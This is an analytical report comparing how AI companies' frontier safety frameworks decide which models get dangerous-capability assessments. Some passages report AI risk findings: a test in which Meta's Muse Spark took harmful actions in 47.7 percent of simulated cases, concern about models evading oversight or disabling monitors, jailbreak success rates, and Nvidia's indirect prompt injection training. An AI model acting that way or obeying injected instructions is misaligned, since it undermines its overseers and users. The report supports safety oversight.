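Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) came out on 17 April and is the most recent version listed in Google DeepMind's *The Frontier Safety Framework*. The company promises a "critical capability assessment" before the first external deployment of a new frontier model, to test how close the model is to the framework's capability thresholds. These thresholds concern weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and AI research and misalignment.

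The glossary defines frontier models as general-purpose models with "high-impact capabilities" whose general abilities "near or exceed those of other Google models". The baseline is again the developer's own models, presumably its best ones, although the definition doesn't specify this. The word "near" is useful because it covers a model slightly less capable than Google's best, such as a smaller, cheaper model released alongside the flagship, but the company doesn't specify how near a model has to be.

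Later versions of a model have to pass through a filter. Google DeepMind counts two versions as the same model if their basic abilities come mainly from the same foundational training run. Before it releases the later version, it checks whether a further critical capability assessment is needed. There are two conditions, and both have to hold:

1. The version has meaningful new capabilities or material increases in performance.
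2. The company believes the increase could materially undermine its reasons for considering the model's risks acceptable.

The second condition allows the company to ignore improvements that don't affect safety. If the earlier version was far below the biological threshold, the company doesn't need to repeat the biological tests because the new one has a better sense of humor. However, the company has to judge whether the danger has increased before it runs the tests designed to measure it. To reduce this problem, it sometimes runs lighter, automated versions of the dangerous-capability tests first. It may also check models that are not on the frontier, though it doesn't promise to.

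Google DeepMind compares a later version with the last checkpoint that had a critical capability assessment, so small changes can add up, as they did under Anthropic's old rule. But the company sets no size for the total change that would require another assessment, and no deadline for one. Its first framework, in May 2024, aimed to evaluate its models at every sixfold rise in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. Version 3.1 instead relies partly on "alert thresholds", which the company sets slightly below the main capability thresholds for warning that a model might cross one before its next assessment. The right margin is hard to choose without knowing how long it has to last. The company writes that it may test more often or adjust the margin if progress is fast.

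Internal deployment gets less protection than external release. Google must run a critical capability assessment only when it plans to release a model externally, and it can skip the assessment for low-risk releases, such as one to a few trusted testers, if an internal governance body accepts the risk. For a model that stays inside Google, the company states only that it manages risk "as appropriate" throughout development.

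Google DeepMind's framework has rules for "high-risk internal deployments", in which Google employees use a model for work such as automating AI research or building security infrastructure. If a model has reached one of the thresholds for AI research or misalignment, a governance body must find the remaining risk acceptable before such use begins. But the framework sets no definite time for checking whether a model has reached a threshold. A model that employees use heavily but customers never see, like Anthropic's Model 2, could therefore go a long time without the assessment that would bring these rules into effect. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside analysis, considers the new version an improvement overall but says it still depends on internal judgment with limited external accountability.

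How a company defines a release can determine when the public sees its safety test results. In March 2025, under an earlier version of the framework, Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public as an "experimental" version, without the model card in which it normally summarizes its safety tests. It told TechCrunch that it had already tested the model and would publish the card when the model became generally available. Google published a first card about three weeks after the launch. Under version 3.1 of the framework, a public experiment is plainly an external deployment, so Google DeepMind has to assess the model first. But it doesn't promise in that version to publish the results, so a similar delay would still be consistent with the framework.

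### Magic and Naver

Two smaller companies that signed the Seoul commitments also chose numerical triggers. Magic, an American startup that builds AI for programming, set its trigger in its 2024 AGI Readiness Policy as a score above 50 percent on LiveCodeBench, a public set of programming problems. If a model passed that score, Magic would add a full system of tests for dangerous abilities to the policy before releasing the model or developing it much further.

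A fixed score needs no baseline model, and a developer can't stay below it by improving in small steps. Anyone with access to the model can check whether it reaches the score. However, a coding score is a poor guide to what a model knows about pathogens, and once a company's models have passed the score, the trigger no longer helps decide which new ones to assess. LiveCodeBench also gains new problems over time, so 50 percent in one year may not represent the same ability as 50 percent in the next.

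In its AI Safety Framework, also from 2024, the South Korean internet company Naver aims to evaluate its most capable systems every three months, or sooner if their performance has increased sixfold. This resembles Anthropic's old rule, with a shorter interval and a larger factor. A sixfold increase in performance is difficult to interpret without a measure like effective compute, because a model that scores 60 percent on a test can't later score 360 percent. The three-month interval is much clearer, and it will usually trigger the evaluation unless Naver's models improve extremely fast.

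## How Meta and Microsoft use the industry frontier

Meta and Microsoft published their first safety frameworks in February 2025. Both used an industry baseline, so a model less capable than the industry's leading models could be exempt from most of the framework's requirements. Both companies have since rewritten these clauses. Meta now also compares new models with its own earlier ones, while Microsoft decides which models to check first based on which ones the law covers.

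### Meta's two definitions in 2025

Meta (2025) defined frontier AI twice in its original Frontier AI Framework, and the definitions disagree. The scope section follows the Seoul commitments and covers forthcoming models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. The appendix drops the word "match" and covers only models that "exceed" them. A Meta model exactly level with the best from OpenAI or Google was therefore covered by the scope section but not by the appendix. Meta seems to have treated the appendix as authoritative, since its later change log quotes that version as the old definition. On that reading, Meta had to build the most capable model in the world before its framework covered anything. (Nvidia's wording is stricter still.)

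Meta also compared its models with what was already available when it judged how dangerous they were. A model reached the critical threshold only if it would "uniquely enable" an attack, meaning that the attack would not happen without that model. If a rival's model could enable the same attack, Meta's model did not reach this threshold. A lower threshold, for models that gave attackers "significant uplift", did not require uniqueness, but it applied only to models that the framework covered.

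### Meta's definition since April 2026

Meta replaced this document on 7 April 2026. The scope section of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* no longer makes any comparison and refers only to "Frontier AI", which the appendix defines. The term covers a new or substantially modified general-purpose model that Meta is developing for deployment, if at least one of these is true:

- The model is reasonably likely to be more capable than "our existing models or the most advanced models" in chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks or loss of control.
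- It is reasonably likely to be at least as advanced as a model that Meta has already found could contribute substantially to a catastrophe without safeguards.
- Meta used at least 10^26 operations to train it, including fine-tuning and other later training.

Beating Meta's own models is evidently enough to meet the first condition, although the "or" could be read as requiring a model to beat both groups. Meta wrote that it covered Muse Spark, the first model it assessed under the new framework, because the model was likely to exceed Meta's own existing models.

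This is a large change for a company that trails the leaders. The framework now covers each new Meta flagship, and a model that is strong in one dangerous subject can qualify even if it isn't the best overall. The condition about models already found dangerous also sets a minimum threshold that doesn't rise when rivals improve.

The compute condition will probably cover less over time. According to Fortune (2026), Meta claimed that its new methods matched the abilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the compute. If methods improve that quickly, an ability that once took 10^26 operations will soon take 10^25, and only the other two conditions could then cover a model with that ability.

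Meta also changed its response to risk in covered models, from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations" for critical risk and from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations" for high risk. The old version already allowed Meta to proceed once it had reduced the risk, so the change is partly one of emphasis. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026) called the new framework "more rigorous", which is plainly true of its coverage but more debatable for its response to risk.

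### Which Meta models count

Llama 4 Maverick, released in April 2025, was probably outside the old appendix's definition, because Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro had come out some weeks earlier and was generally stronger. The case for covering Maverick is slightly better under the scope section, which uses the word "match", but it is still not strong.

Muse Spark, released in April 2026, shows how much the wording can matter. According to Meta's *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report*, the model was competitive with the leading models on most measures but well behind them at hacking. Muse Spark solved 65.4 percent of the challenges in Cybench, a set of hacking exercises, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had solved 93 percent of a nearly identical set. Yet Meta could not rule out that Muse Spark, without safeguards, would contribute substantially to a chemical or biological attack. Meta rated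 the model "high risk" in that area, added safeguards, and released it once it judged the remaining risk to be moderate or lower.

The old appendix would probably not have required any of this. Muse Spark beat GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro on a few biology tests but lost to both on others. Someone could argue that those wins meant it exceeded the leading models, since the old definition didn't specify whether a lead in one subject was enough.

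The new definition also covers Meta's later flagships. Meta (2026) again found high risk before safeguards in Muse Spark 1.1, released in July. In September, Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, called Muse Spark 1.3 "very competitive with frontier models" in Axios' *Meta debuts Muse Spark 1.3 as personal agent work continues* (2026). A model that is only competitive would not have met the old "exceed" test, but it meets the new one if it improves on Meta's earlier models in a risk area. Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026) introduced two models in October as the company's most capable, so the new definition clearly covers them.

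Meta has also assessed Muse Spark Contemplating, a mode that runs several agents at once on top of Muse Spark. OpenAI, whose Pro models similarly make several attempts in parallel, might have treated such a mode as a setting. Meta's *Muse Spark Contemplating Safety & Preparedness Report* covers all three risk areas and finds that the risk levels did not change.

Muse Ember, which Meta released on 9 November as its smallest model, is hard to classify under Meta's framework. Meta's *Introducing Our Smallest, Most Efficient Model* (2026) puts it level with Claude Haiku 5.5, one of Anthropic's cheaper models, on a general index of ability. Ember is surely less capable than Muse Wonder, and a model built to be small is unlikely to have taken 10^26 operations to train. The framework therefore covers Ember only if it is as advanced as a model Meta has already found dangerous, most likely the original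 Muse Spark. It may be, since small models often catch up with older flagships. But the results in Meta's announcement are for agents, coding, documents and images, which don't show whether Ember matches Muse Spark in biology.

### Microsoft's two checks

Microsoft assesses models in two stages. It starts with a "leading indicator assessment", which uses general benchmarks to look for precursors to dangerous abilities. Microsoft tests for six of these, including scientific reasoning, advanced software engineering and tool use. If a model shows "frontier capabilities", Microsoft runs a deeper assessment of whether it could help with weapons or cyberattacks, or do expert work such as AI research on its own.

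Microsoft's *Frontier Governance Framework* (2025) required the lighter check for models that its teams were optimizing for frontier capabilities, models that it otherwise expected to have those capabilities, and any model pretrained with more than 10^26 operations. A footnote defined frontier capabilities as a significant jump beyond "the existing capability frontier" in one of the six skills, or performance beyond the frontier in most of them. This industry baseline was demanding, because a model could tie with the best in the world on all six skills, or lead narrowly on three and tie on the rest, without qualifying for the deeper assessment. The lighter check was easier to trigger, because teams had to run it on any model they were optimizing for frontier capabilities, even if the model fell short.

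Microsoft dropped the footnote a year later. Its *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) applies the lighter check to every model subject to frontier-model requirements under laws such as the EU AI Act and the California and New York statutes. Those laws rely heavily on training compute, so the lighter check no longer depends on how a model compares with the industry frontier.

A model still gets the deeper assessment if it demonstrates "frontier capabilities", but Microsoft no longer defines that term. If its staff use the definition in the old footnote, the industry baseline still applies at this stage, and a model that trails its rivals gets general benchmarks but no direct test of whether it could help someone make a weapon. If they compare the model with Microsoft's own earlier models, or with a fixed score, many more models qualify for the deeper assessment. Outsiders can't tell from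 the framework which comparison Microsoft uses.

Microsoft runs the lighter check during and after pretraining, after later training, and before deployment, and repeats it at least every six months. It used to repeat the deeper assessment every six months too, but now repeats it only if a deployed model's risks change materially, for example because customers can fine-tune it.

### OpenAI's models and Microsoft's own

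Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service, Azure, and builds them into its products. It also trains its own models under the name MAI (Microsoft AI). Microsoft's framework mentions neither group by name, but the company says it governs "first party frontier model development at Microsoft". An OpenAI model that Microsoft offers unchanged is therefore presumably outside it and covered by OpenAI's Preparedness Framework instead. Microsoft has a broader AI governance program for everything it deploys, but that program is separate from its commitments on catastrophic risk.

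An OpenAI model could enter the framework only if Microsoft fine-tuned it. Microsoft runs the lighter check if it fine-tunes another company's model with more than a third of the compute used to train the original. If the original compute is unknown, the threshold is a third of 10^25 operations, or about 3.3 × 10^24. Ordinary customization takes far less than that. For a model that took 3 × 10^26 operations, Microsoft could use up to 10^26 on fine-tuning before this rule applied, though one of the laws might cover the fine-tuned model sooner.

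It makes sense not to repeat all of OpenAI's tests, because a model's knowledge of pathogens is the same on either company's servers. But the safeguards may differ, since a cloud host can run its own filters, monitoring and account checks. OpenAI's conclusion that a model is safe enough in ChatGPT therefore does not necessarily hold for the same model on Azure.

MAI models are first-party, so the framework can apply to them. Under the 2025 version, an MAI model ranked tenth needed a check only if Microsoft had aimed or expected it to reach the frontier, or had pretrained it with more than 10^26 operations. It now needs the lighter check whenever the laws cover it, regardless of its rank, but it may still not get the deeper assessment.

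### The argument from marginal risk

The case for an industry baseline rests on marginal risk, which is the danger a model adds to what would exist without it. Set out in steps, the argument runs:

1. If people can already get a dangerous ability elsewhere, another model with the same ability adds little risk.
2. A model behind the frontier has no dangerous ability that the leading models lack.
3. Tests for dangerous abilities are costly.
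4. Developers should therefore test only models at the frontier.

Meta's test results provide evidence for the claim about existing availability. The company tested Muse Spark and three unnamed open-weight models on the steps that most often stop people from making and using weapons. The best of the three scored 56.3 on biological threats, ahead of Muse Spark's 50.0, and tied with it at 92.0 on carrying out an operation. It scored lower on chemical threats, at 53.3 to Muse Spark's 66.7. These results suggest that anyone planning a biological attack could already download a model about as useful as Muse Spark.

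The claim that trailing models offer nothing new is weaker. Muse Spark was far behind at hacking but close to the leading models in biology, so its general rank was a poor guide to its ability in particular subjects.

Developers have good reason to avoid the cost of fully testing every model, and they can do so without an industry baseline. Under Meta's current framework, cyber testing starts with simple hacking challenges. If a model solves fewer than 75 percent in every category, with ten attempts at each challenge, Meta rates its cyber risk as moderate or lower and doesn't need to run the harder tests. Microsoft's lighter check also lets it skip expensive tests on weak models. Both methods measure what a model can do, which can't be determined from its position in the market.

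### The best model an attacker can use

A stronger closed model from another developer doesn't help an attacker if it refuses to answer. Meta's testers left Claude Opus 4.6 out of their comparison of chemical and biological abilities because it refused so many questions. In a test of social engineering (tricking people into giving up money or access), they compared Muse Spark only with open-weight models, again because the closed models refused.

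Leading models don't always refuse prohibited requests. In the same report, an automated attacker that adapted over several turns got Claude Opus 4.6 to break general content rules in 31.7 percent of cases, GPT-5.4 in 37.6 percent and Muse Spark in 44.6 percent. A determined attacker might therefore get prohibited content from a leading model, but the model's developer can close accounts and fix weaknesses as it learns of them, which it can't do for a downloaded copy.

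Which baseline makes sense depends on which models an attacker can use. Suppose the best hosted model scores 90 on a test of dangerous biology but reliably refuses to help, and the best downloadable model scores 60. A new downloadable model that scores 75 raises the ability available to an attacker by 15 points. An industry baseline still exempts it because it scores 15 points below the hosted model, which the attacker can't use.

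The same problem applies to the open-weight model that did so well in Meta's tests. Because that model already existed, Muse Spark arguably added little biological risk. But open-weight models usually trail the best closed models when they come out. If this one did, an industry baseline would have exempted it too, and nobody would have had to check it before release.

### Models that act on their own

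The marginal-risk argument was made for misuse, where an attacker chooses among the available models. It doesn't apply to loss of control, where the concern is that a model might evade its developer's oversight or sabotage the developer's work. A company that gives a badly behaved model access to its code and computers is in danger from that model, regardless of what its rivals sell. Meta accepts much of this in its new framework, where it writes that loss-of-control risks may be about as likely in internal deployment as in any other kind.

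Weaker models can also behave worse than stronger ones. Meta ran Agentic Misalignment, a test that gives a model the chance to take harmful actions in a simulated setting, and found that Muse Spark took them in 47.7 percent of cases. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 never did, while Gemini 3.1 Pro did slightly more often than Muse Spark. Meta's framework gives 50 percent as an example of the highest acceptable rate, so Muse Spark narrowly passed.

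One can reasonably argue that bad behavior is catastrophic only in a very capable model. Meta took roughly this view of Muse Spark, which it rated as moderate or lower for loss of control because the model lacked the necessary abilities. But this argument depends on what a model can do, not on how it compares with other models. If a certain level of skill lets a model disable its monitors, the danger is the same whether the model is first or tenth in the industry.

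### As the frontier rises

An industry baseline also gets looser every year without anyone editing the document, because a model must be more capable to match the best on the market. Suppose the hypothetical company Alder's framework now covers any model at least as capable as the best on the market. Suppose also that any model scoring at least 70 on a general test can give a novice useful help with a biological weapon. In the first year, Alder's new flagship scores 72 and ties for the lead. Alder tests it, finds the danger and adds safeguards. Over the next two years, Alder releases two better flagships. It also releases two small models that anyone can download, each as capable as the first flagship.

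The last three columns show which releases are covered by an industry baseline, by an own-best baseline, and by a floor set at the first model that Alder found dangerous.

| Alder's release | Score | Best on the market | Industry baseline | Own-best baseline | Floor of 72 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, flagship | 72 | 72 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| Year 2, flagship | 79 | 82 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
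| Year 2, small model | 72 | 82 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |
| Year 3, flagship | 87 | 91 | Not covered | Covered | Covered |
| Year 3, small model | 72 | 91 | Not covered | Not covered | Covered |

All five models could help the novice, but the industry baseline requires Alder to test only the first. The flagship from the third year is fifteen points better than the model that needed safeguards, but it isn't covered. The own-best baseline covers the flagships but not the small models, which are the easiest to misuse because Alder gives away their weights. Only the floor covers all five models, and Meta's new definition would too because it combines an own-best comparison with a floor of this kind.

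### What defenders of the industry baseline can reply

One reply is that a score of 72 matters less in the third year than in the first, because attackers have already had two years to use better models and defenders have had two years to prepare. This is fairly convincing for cyberattacks, since companies can use strong models to find and fix the flaws that a weaker model would exploit. It is less convincing for biology, since instructions for growing a dangerous virus still work after a better model exists. And if the models that scored 82 and 91 were well guarded, Alder's small model may be the first that a novice can misuse.

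A second reply is that a fixed floor eventually covers nearly every model. If models that run on a phone score 72 in the fifth year, Alder would have to assess dozens of them. It could avoid some of that work by running quick tests first and reusing its safeguards. Meta presumes that a model with only minor modifications has the same risk level as the original and needs at least equivalent protection. The workload would still grow, and at some point Alder might reasonably want to raise the floor. It would then have to edit its framework and explain why the old level was no longer dangerous. With an industry baseline, the floor rises automatically, even if models at the old level are as dangerous as before.

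Defenders also worry about competition. Meta's *Our Approach to Frontier AI*, published with the 2025 framework, argued that open models level the playing field and encourage innovation. A rule that spares trailing companies the cost of testing helps them catch up. A company that holds back a dangerous model may also lose customers to a rival that sells something equally dangerous, with no gain in safety. The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treats the choice of baseline as an open question because a fixed baseline may handicap careful developers and a moving one may bring what it calls "risk creep".

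Risk creep can happen even if every developer is honest. Each company may correctly find that its model adds little risk beyond that of models its rivals already sell, but these small additions can add up to a large increase. Some developers guard against this by leaving AI out of the comparison. Excerpts collected by METR show that OpenAI measures a model's biological help to novices against the tools available in 2021, and that Google DeepMind used a baseline without generative AI. Meta made a similar change in 2026. Its framework covers only "net new" catastrophes, and it used to exclude any that people could already cause with existing tools. It now excludes those that people could cause without general-purpose AI, so the availability of a rival's chatbot no longer rules a catastrophe out.

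The concern about competition is a better argument for weighing marginal risk when deciding on a release than for skipping the tests. A developer can't know how much risk its model adds until it has measured what the model can do. In Microsoft's deeper assessment, staff first test the model for dangerous abilities and then consider how much it adds beyond existing tools, including open-weight models that anyone can download.

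## Nvidia and the model that must surpass all others

Nvidia is the leading maker of chips for training AI models. It also trains its own models, many of which anyone can download. Its safety framework, *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), took effect in August 2025 and appears to be the current version. The framework defines a frontier model even more narrowly than Meta's old appendix did, but it also has a separate scoring system that covers many more models. The definition and the scoring system are hard to reconcile.

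### Better than every model in existence

Nvidia defines a frontier model as a highly capable general-purpose model that can perform many "undefined tasks" and "exceeds the capabilities present in the most advanced models currently in existence". Much of this follows the Seoul definition, which covers models that "match or exceed" the most advanced ones. Nvidia dropped "match or" and added "currently in existence" without explaining either change.

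Suppose the best model in the world scores 80 on a general test. A new Nvidia model that also scores 80 is a frontier model under the Seoul definition but not under Nvidia's. If it scores 81, it meets both. But if a rival releases a model a month later that scores 83, Nvidia's model stops being a frontier model under Nvidia's definition, although it is as capable as before and probably has more users. The same could happen under the Seoul definition, which doesn't specify the date of the comparison. The word "currently" in Nvidia's definition more or less settles that the baseline moves as new models are released.

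If every developer adopted this definition, only the company in first place would have a frontier model, and if two companies tied for first, neither would.

The words "in existence" make the definition even stricter, because they include models that nobody outside a rival company can use. Read literally, the definition required any new Nvidia model in the summer of 2026 to beat Anthropic's unreleased Model 2, which Nvidia had no way to test. In practice, Nvidia's staff would presumably rely on published results.

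Simkin and colleagues also state that frontier models "are not currently under development at NVIDIA". The promises that Nvidia made only for frontier models therefore covered none of its models when the framework took effect. Nvidia was already making general-purpose language models, but under this definition even a very large one is not a frontier model if the company developing it expects to trail the leader.

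### A score from 1 to 5

The framework's other test starts while a product is being designed. Nvidia gives separate model risk scores from 1 to 5 for the product's intended use, capabilities and autonomy. The highest becomes the product's overall score and determines how much oversight it gets. The table gives some of Nvidia's examples.

| Score | Intended use | Capabilities | Autonomy | Oversight |
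|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Retail, entertainment, no intended industry | Object detection, translation | Responds to requests | Engineers document test results |
| 2 | Manufacturing, finance, education | Text generation, speech synthesis | Deterministic agent | Engineers document test results |
| 3 | Healthcare, transportation, politics | Molecule discovery, image manipulation | Non-deterministic agent | Engineers also document safeguards, with periodic reviews |
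| 4 | Defense and security | Biometric identification, many "distinct" capabilities | Autonomous agent with human oversight | Detailed assessment and approval by the business unit's leader |
| 5 | None listed | Many "undefined" capabilities | Autonomous agent that acts without user approval | Detailed assessment and approval by an independent committee |

Nvidia's example of an independent committee is its own AI ethics committee, so "independent" presumably means independent of the product team.

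Simkin and colleagues call these criteria "a more effective proxy for risk" than compute thresholds, though they acknowledge that such a simple method has reliability problems. In one of their examples, an object-detection model is fairly low-risk when it monitors stock in a shop, but the same type of model is riskier when it identifies surgical instruments, because a mistake could injure a patient. The two models might take the same amount of compute to train.

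This argument works well for specialized products, and Nvidia makes many of them. It is weaker for a general-purpose model, because the developer doesn't know how people will use it. The score then depends mostly on whether staff consider the model's capabilities "distinct" (a 4) or "undefined" (a 5). Two careful people could disagree about that, though they would probably agree on roughly how many operations the training took.

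### Turning a 5 into a 4

Ordinary safeguards don't lower the score. Nvidia's example is the vision software in an automated vehicle, which stays at 3 even if it sees perfectly and has backups. But Nvidia can lower a score by restricting what a product is used for, in two steps:

1. It tests the model under a well-defined set of operating conditions.
2. It uses technical controls to prevent the model from operating outside them.

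For example, Nvidia could take a general language model that scores 5, test how well it answers questions about factory machinery, and sell it only inside a maintenance tool that blocks all other requests. The model could then score 4. It would still need a detailed assessment, but the leader of the business unit could approve it instead of the committee.

This makes some sense, since a model that can only discuss machinery is not much use to a bioterrorist. But the lower score is justified only while the restriction holds, and users often find ways around such controls. The person who approves the product may also have the strongest interest in selling it.

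### Scoring the hazards

In the detailed assessment, staff list the ways in which a product could cause harm and score each of these hazards from 1 to 64. The formula is:

Risk = frequency × (duration + speed of onset) × (detectability + predictability)

Frequency ranges from 1 to 4, and each of the other factors ranges from 0.5 to 2. Hazards get higher numbers if they last longer, arrive faster, or are harder to detect or predict.

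None of these factors directly measures how many people would be harmed. Suppose an engineer rates an artificial pandemic as very unlikely (1), permanent (2), rapid (1), and as hard as possible to detect (2) and predict (2). Its score is 1 × 3 × 4 = 12. The engineer then rates the risk of a shop's chatbot giving customers the wrong opening hours as very likely (4), transient (0.5), rapid (1), hard to detect (1) and moderately predictable (1). Its score is also 12 (4 × 1.5 × 2).

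Simkin and colleagues write that the relative level of risk matters more than the exact numbers, but in this example the relative level is the problem. They acknowledge that their usual method suits products with well-defined capabilities and a known use. For frontier models, they add stress tests based on "extreme but plausible scenarios", and they list the hazards as cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. These tests are the part of the framework best suited to catastrophic risks, so it matters a great deal which models count as frontier.

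### Where the two tests conflict

An ordinary general-purpose language model seems to deserve a 5 for capabilities. Its users might ask it for poetry, tax advice or computer code, and its developer can't list every possible use in advance. The model doesn't have to be better than its rivals to get this score.

Yet Simkin and colleagues sometimes equate a score of 5, which they call MR5, with frontier status. They describe many undefined capabilities, or a high level of autonomy, as the threshold for "MR5 (frontier models)". This contradicts their definition, because dozens of models have open-ended capabilities but at most one can exceed all the others.

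The most natural way to reconcile the two is to assume that every frontier model scores 5 but not every model that scores 5 is a frontier model. This would also explain how Nvidia could make general-purpose models while saying that it had no frontier models in development. A general-purpose model that trails the leaders would then need a detailed assessment and the committee's approval, but not the extra stress tests. If instead every model that scores 5 is a frontier model, the trailing model needs the stress tests too.

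### Nemotron 3 Ultra

Nvidia released Nemotron 3 Ultra on 4 June 2026 and published its weights. The model has 550 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training, and uses 55 billion of them at a time. Nvidia's technical report, *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), calls it the company's most capable model yet, so a framework that used Nvidia's own best earlier model as its baseline would clearly cover it.

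Nvidia's definition clearly excludes Ultra. In the results that Nvidia (2026) published with the model, Ultra came first on only two of 35 lines in a comparison with six other open models, one for finding information in very long texts and one for avoiding made-up answers. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of difficult expert questions, it scored 26.7 without tools, while the Chinese model DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 37.7. The testing firm Artificial Analysis ranked Ultra first among American open-weight models but below DeepSeek V4 Pro and another Chinese model, GLM-5.2, according to *Nvidia's Nemotron Goes Big*. The Seoul definition would probably exclude Ultra too, so the absence of "match or" from Nvidia's definition makes little difference in this case.

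The risk score leads to a different answer. Nvidia (2026) describes Ultra in its model card as a "frontier-scale general purpose reasoning and chat model". "Frontier-scale" may refer only to its size, but "general purpose" fits the description of a 5. Nvidia could argue for a 4 by listing coding, mathematics and tool use as distinct capabilities. However, it also recommends the model for "other AI-powered applications", which leaves the use undefined.

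Autonomy supports the same conclusion. Nvidia's *LLM Info* describes the Nemotron family as designed for agents that make thousands of calls to a model over several hours. The weights alone are not an agent, but a developer can use them to build one that acts without asking for approval, and that agent would score 5 for autonomy.

Nvidia also can't use the restriction method to lower Ultra's score to 4, because it has no technical control over what people do with a model they have downloaded, even if the license forbids certain uses.

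Nvidia's scoring system does better here than a compute threshold would, because it can require a detailed assessment of a model that falls below the threshold. By a common rule of thumb, Ultra took roughly 6.6 × 10^24 operations to pretrain, far below the 10^26 threshold that Meta and Microsoft have used in their frameworks.

### What Nvidia published about Ultra's safety

*Nemotron 3 Ultra* describes the model's safety training in some detail. Nvidia used about 135,000 examples of safe responses, a third in English and the rest translated into six other languages. It also trained a separate model, an "agentic safety teacher", that helped train Ultra to resist indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent will read.

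For instance, a user might ask an agent to summarize a support ticket in which an attacker has hidden an instruction to delete or leak data. To produce difficult examples, Nvidia had one of its models, Nemotron 3 Super, keep rewriting the hidden instruction until a smaller model, Nemotron 3 Nano, obeyed it. Nvidia kept only the attacks that worked. An agent passed if it did not use the attacker's chosen tool in the way the attacker wanted.

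This work is useful, especially for a model designed to run agents, but it addresses whether an attacker can hijack the model, not whether the model can help its own user make a weapon or break into a network. The main results in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* include no tests of those dangerous abilities, nor do they include WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge that Nvidia names in its framework. The body of the report doesn't cite the framework, although at least two of the four people who wrote the framework, Leon Derczynski and Christopher Parisien, also contributed to the report.

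The main model card doesn't give a risk score or mention the framework. This is surprising because Simkin and colleagues write that Nvidia stores "all relevant data" from its risk evaluations in model cards. The main card links to a separate safety subcard, which may contain more. The subcard for Nvidia's *Nemotron 3 Nano* covers the model's applications, any "life critical impact" and how Nvidia screened harmful material out of the data.

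Readers can't tell from the main card or the body of the technical report whether Nvidia scored Ultra as a 5, completed a detailed assessment, obtained the committee's approval or tested for severe risks. Nvidia may well have taken the first three steps, and it may also have run the tests without putting the results in either place.

### Which promises still bind

For a model like Ultra, the force of several promises depends on what "frontier" means. The table assumes that Ultra scores 5.

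| Nvidia's promise | If "frontier" means better than every other model | If a score of 5 is enough |
|---|---|---|
| Limit access to the weights to essential staff at first | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| Restrict fine-tuning without safeguards in Nvidia's own software | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| Stress-test the model for extreme risks | Doesn't apply | Applies |
| Complete a detailed assessment and get the committee's approval | Applies | Applies |
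| Record the risk evaluation in the model card | Applies | Applies |
| Scan for weaknesses with Garak, Nvidia's automated testing tool, before release | Applies | Applies |

The promises about weights and fine-tuning matter little once Nvidia has published the weights. Losing the stress tests is more serious, because a committee can't properly assess dangers that nobody has measured.

One sentence in the framework may partly fill this gap. Simkin and colleagues write that Nvidia is "committed to conducting comprehensive testing" for systemic risks before public deployment, and they don't explicitly limit the commitment to frontier models. It would be reasonable to hold Nvidia to it for Ultra, though Nvidia could reply that the surrounding passage is about frontier models, and the definition would support that reply.

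The promises that clearly apply, a detailed assessment and a review outside the product team, could stop a bad release. But they are promises about procedure. Nvidia sets no level of ability or hazard score at which it must halt, and says only that it has ways to pause development "when necessary". The committee could therefore approve a model with a very high hazard score without breaking any rule in the framework.

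Nvidia could remove much of the conflict by deleting the comparison with other models from its definition. A frontier model would then be a highly capable general-purpose model that can perform many undefined tasks, which is close to what a capabilities score of 5 already means.

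## Amazon's undefined "frontier model"

Nvidia's definition of a frontier model excludes nearly every model. Amazon also limits its safety framework to frontier models but never defines the term. Amazon published its *Frontier Model Safety Framework* in February 2025 for the Paris summit and doesn't appear to have replaced it. Its central promise is not to deploy "frontier AI models developed by Amazon" that exceed certain risk thresholds unless appropriate safeguards are in place.

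A model crosses one of these thresholds if it can do any of the following:

- guide a non-expert well enough that they could reliably produce and use a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- help a moderately skilled attacker discover valuable new software flaws and automate attacks on them
- completely replace human researchers in developing frontier models that pose severe risks

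Amazon tests for these abilities with "maximal capability evaluations", which are meant to find the most a model can do. If a model crosses a threshold, Amazon adds safeguards, tests them, and doesn't launch the model until senior leaders approve.

The weapons and hacking thresholds count only help that goes beyond "other publicly available research or tools". Amazon gives internet search as an example. A rival's open-weight model is arguably a publicly available tool too, and if Amazon includes such models, its thresholds will rise as other companies release better ones.

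### What "frontier" could mean

The framework hints at which models count as frontier models. Amazon writes that the risks it has in mind are unique to such models "as they scale in size and capability", which suggests large models, but it doesn't specify a size. It also describes the framework as consistent with the Seoul commitments, so a reader could use the Seoul definition, which few if any of Amazon's models would have met.

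The text fits a broader reading better. Amazon refers in the opening paragraph to the capabilities of "Amazon's frontier models", as if it already had some. Its most capable released model at the time was Nova Pro, well behind the leading models. Amazon's *Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework*, a voluntary submission to the OECD, also says the safety framework applies to the Nova models. So "frontier" probably means something like Amazon's own best general-purpose models, though the safety framework doesn't commit the company to that definition.

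### Models that Amazon sells but didn't build

The words "developed by Amazon" are clearer, and they exclude a large part of Amazon's AI business. Through its cloud service Bedrock, Amazon sells access to other companies' models as well as its own. In December 2026 it announced that Bedrock would offer OpenAI's GPT-6 Cyber, according to クラウド Watch's *AWSがAIエージェント基盤を6層で強化へ、OpenAI「GPT-6 Cyber」のBedrock提供も発表* (2026). Its name suggests that the model specializes in cybersecurity, a subject for which Amazon has a threshold. But because OpenAI developed the model, Amazon's framework doesn't require Amazon to test it.

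Microsoft makes a similar distinction for the OpenAI models on its own cloud. The distinction works less well for a model whose developer has no safety framework, because Amazon could host that model without either company having promised to check it for dangerous abilities.

It is less clear who "developed" a model that Amazon makes by fine-tuning someone else's. Amazon's framework, unlike Microsoft's, has no numerical rule for that case.

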